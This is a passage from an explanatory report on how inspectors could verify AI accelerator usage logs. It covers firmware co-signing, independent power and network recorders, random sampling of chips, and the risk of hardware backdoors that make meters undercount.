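The owner's signature doesn't protect an inspector if the owner also wants usage undercounted. Caliptra has no place for a third signature from the inspector. CHIPS Alliance lets the fuses hold the hash of a list of owner keys, so that an owner can change keys over time. Adding the inspector's key to this list presumably wouldn't help, because a signature from any one key on it would be enough. The inspector could be the sole holder of the owner's key, though the owner would then lose the protection it gives, or the two could share the key through threshold signing. A new design could require three signatures.

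The second signature also has to cover the program that reads the meter. In subsystem mode, Caliptra authenticates a signed list of the accelerator's other firmware before that firmware runs. The inspector should confirm that the chip won't accept this list without the inspector's signature.

The main drawback is delay. Even when a serious flaw needs an urgent fix, the owner can't install the vendor's patch until the inspector has reviewed it. An inspector might also withhold its signature to put pressure on the owner, although chips that already have approved firmware would keep working.

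A cheaper alternative, which needs no change to the chip, is for the inspector to keep its own list of reviewed firmware measurements and reject log entries from any other firmware, even if the vendor lists it as good. The owner could then install an urgent patch at once, and the inspector would treat the hours logged under the new firmware as unverified until it had finished reviewing the patch. This seems the better arrangement for most inspectors. It would also work on an H100 if NVIDIA let the inspector read the firmware.

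Review can fail under either arrangement, because a vendor that wants to hide an undercount can disguise it as an ordinary bug, and reviewers often miss those.

### A recorder from another maker

A second device that measures the accelerator's work from outside doesn't depend on the accelerator's keys, firmware or meter. To falsify the record, the vendor would have to cause false readings on the second device or get that device's maker to help.

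*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* applies this idea to benchmarks. A second physical device repeats the computation and must get exactly the same bits, and its result serves as a witness's signature on the first device's result. Readers who insist on that signature are safe unless the two devices collude. A single dishonest vendor could arrange this if it made both devices, so the second should come from a different vendor and ideally use a chip made in a different fab.

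Apple has applied a related rule to hardware it doesn't make. In June 2026, it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent vendors' roots of trust back the software attestation of any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all Google hardware in the fleet. Apple was still phasing in these protections that summer, and they cover which software is running, not how much work the GPUs do. But they suggest that a large customer can get NVIDIA and its competitors to accept a scheme in which attestation doesn't rely on any single vendor alone.

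To check usage itself, Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy the data that passes between accelerators, and analogue sensors such as power meters. Both sides would vet the devices beforehand, and some versions would fit existing data centres. Neither method is ready, because nobody has yet shown how to confirm from a tap's data that a cluster ran only the declared work, or how to predict a job's power use accurately.

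A power meter's margin of error limits how much hidden work it can reveal. Suppose the inspector can estimate a data centre's total work from its power use to within 2 per cent. With 10,000 accelerators, the vendor and owner could hide the work of 200, which would take about 19 months to reach the EU threshold. With 100,000, they could hide the work of 2,000, which would reach it in 58 days. The second recorder still makes it difficult to hide a larger share of the work.

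Repeating a sample of the work on other machines would give a more exact check. Scher and Thiergart point out that this needs a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country. Its machines would probably contain chips from the same suppliers the inspector already doubts.

### Checking 300 chips out of 10,000

An inspector who has a reliable but slow way to check a chip doesn't have to use it on all of them. Suppose 100 of an owner's 10,000 chips have false logs, and the inspector picks 300 chips at random. The first chip has a 9,900 in 10,000 chance of being honest. If it is, 9,899 of the remaining 9,999 are honest, and so on. The chance of picking only honest chips is

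(9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × … × (9,601 / 9,701) ≈ 0.047

so the sample includes at least one false log with a probability of about 95 per cent. A quick approximation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, which gives almost the same answer. It also shows that the size of the fleet hardly matters. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips had false logs, 300 checks would again have about a 95 per cent chance of including one.

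| Chips with false logs, out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks include one |
|---|---|
| 317 | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 100 | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 1 | 3 per cent |

The first row is the number of chips that would reach the EU threshold if they ran secretly at full speed for a year. An inspector who cares only about frauds of that size could manage with fewer checks.

These figures assume that the inspector can learn the truth about each chip by a route that doesn't depend on whatever falsified the log. The right route depends on the fraud:

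- If somebody forged the log on another computer with a copied secret, the chip's own running total is still correct. The inspector can connect directly to the chip and read it.
- If the firmware miscounts, the chip will report the same false total over a direct cable. The inspector has to read the hardware meter without using that firmware, or compare the log with a second recorder.
- If the meter circuit itself is false, only an outside record will help.

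An inspector who uses the wrong route could check all 10,000 chips and find no false logs. If the route exposes half of the false logs checked, the 95 per cent chance of detection falls to about 78 per cent.

The owner and vendor could also leave 3.2 per cent of each chip's work out of its log, instead of hiding all the work of 317 chips. Every log in a sample would then be false, but the inspector would notice only if the check could detect an error that small.

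The inspector should choose the sample after receiving the hashes of all the logs, so that the owner can't correct the logs it knows the inspector will check. The sample can include only declared chips, so a chip that the owner has hidden in another building can't be selected.

### A deliberately altered chip

All the measures that rely on certificates and signatures assume that the chip contains no hidden circuits. Suppose the vendor adds a small circuit that makes the meter skip every second operation after a particular pattern appears in the data. The chip generates its own secret in front of the witnesses, and its certificate is in the public log with signatures from several countries. The inspector enrols the right key, both signers approve sound firmware, and the chip measures that firmware correctly. The usage log is still false, and no certificate scheme can detect this, because the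 certificates accurately identify the chip but do not describe its circuits.

Other companies besides the vendor could also make such a change. Scher and Thiergart say that both sides would need confidence in every company along the supply chain, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel. They add that hardware backdoors aren't a concern in most security work but are highly relevant here, because the opponents include the most capable states.

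An inspector could look for an altered circuit by taking a chip apart, photographing it layer by layer and comparing the images with the design. The vendor would have to disclose the design, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against its design files as an open research problem. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a hidden trigger might need very few of them. If the vendor put the trigger in the original design, the layout would match the files, and the inspector would have to find the trigger by studying the design.

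Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so the inspector can examine only a sample. By the same sampling calculation, if 1 per cent of the chips were altered, the inspector would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 a chip, that would cost $9 million.

Hardware is easier to study when its design is open. CHIPS Alliance intends vendors to use Caliptra's open circuits without modification, but the rest of the accelerator, including any meter outside Caliptra, would remain closed. Scher and Thiergart cite OpenTitan as a precedent for open hardware and note that open-source processors are far slower than the best AI chips. They expect that building hardware both sides trust could take years of collaboration.

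Speed matters much less in a recorder that only measures power or copies network traffic than in an AI accelerator, so the two sides could build the recorder's chip from a published design on an older production line, where the circuits are larger and easier to photograph. They could also afford to take apart hundreds of samples.
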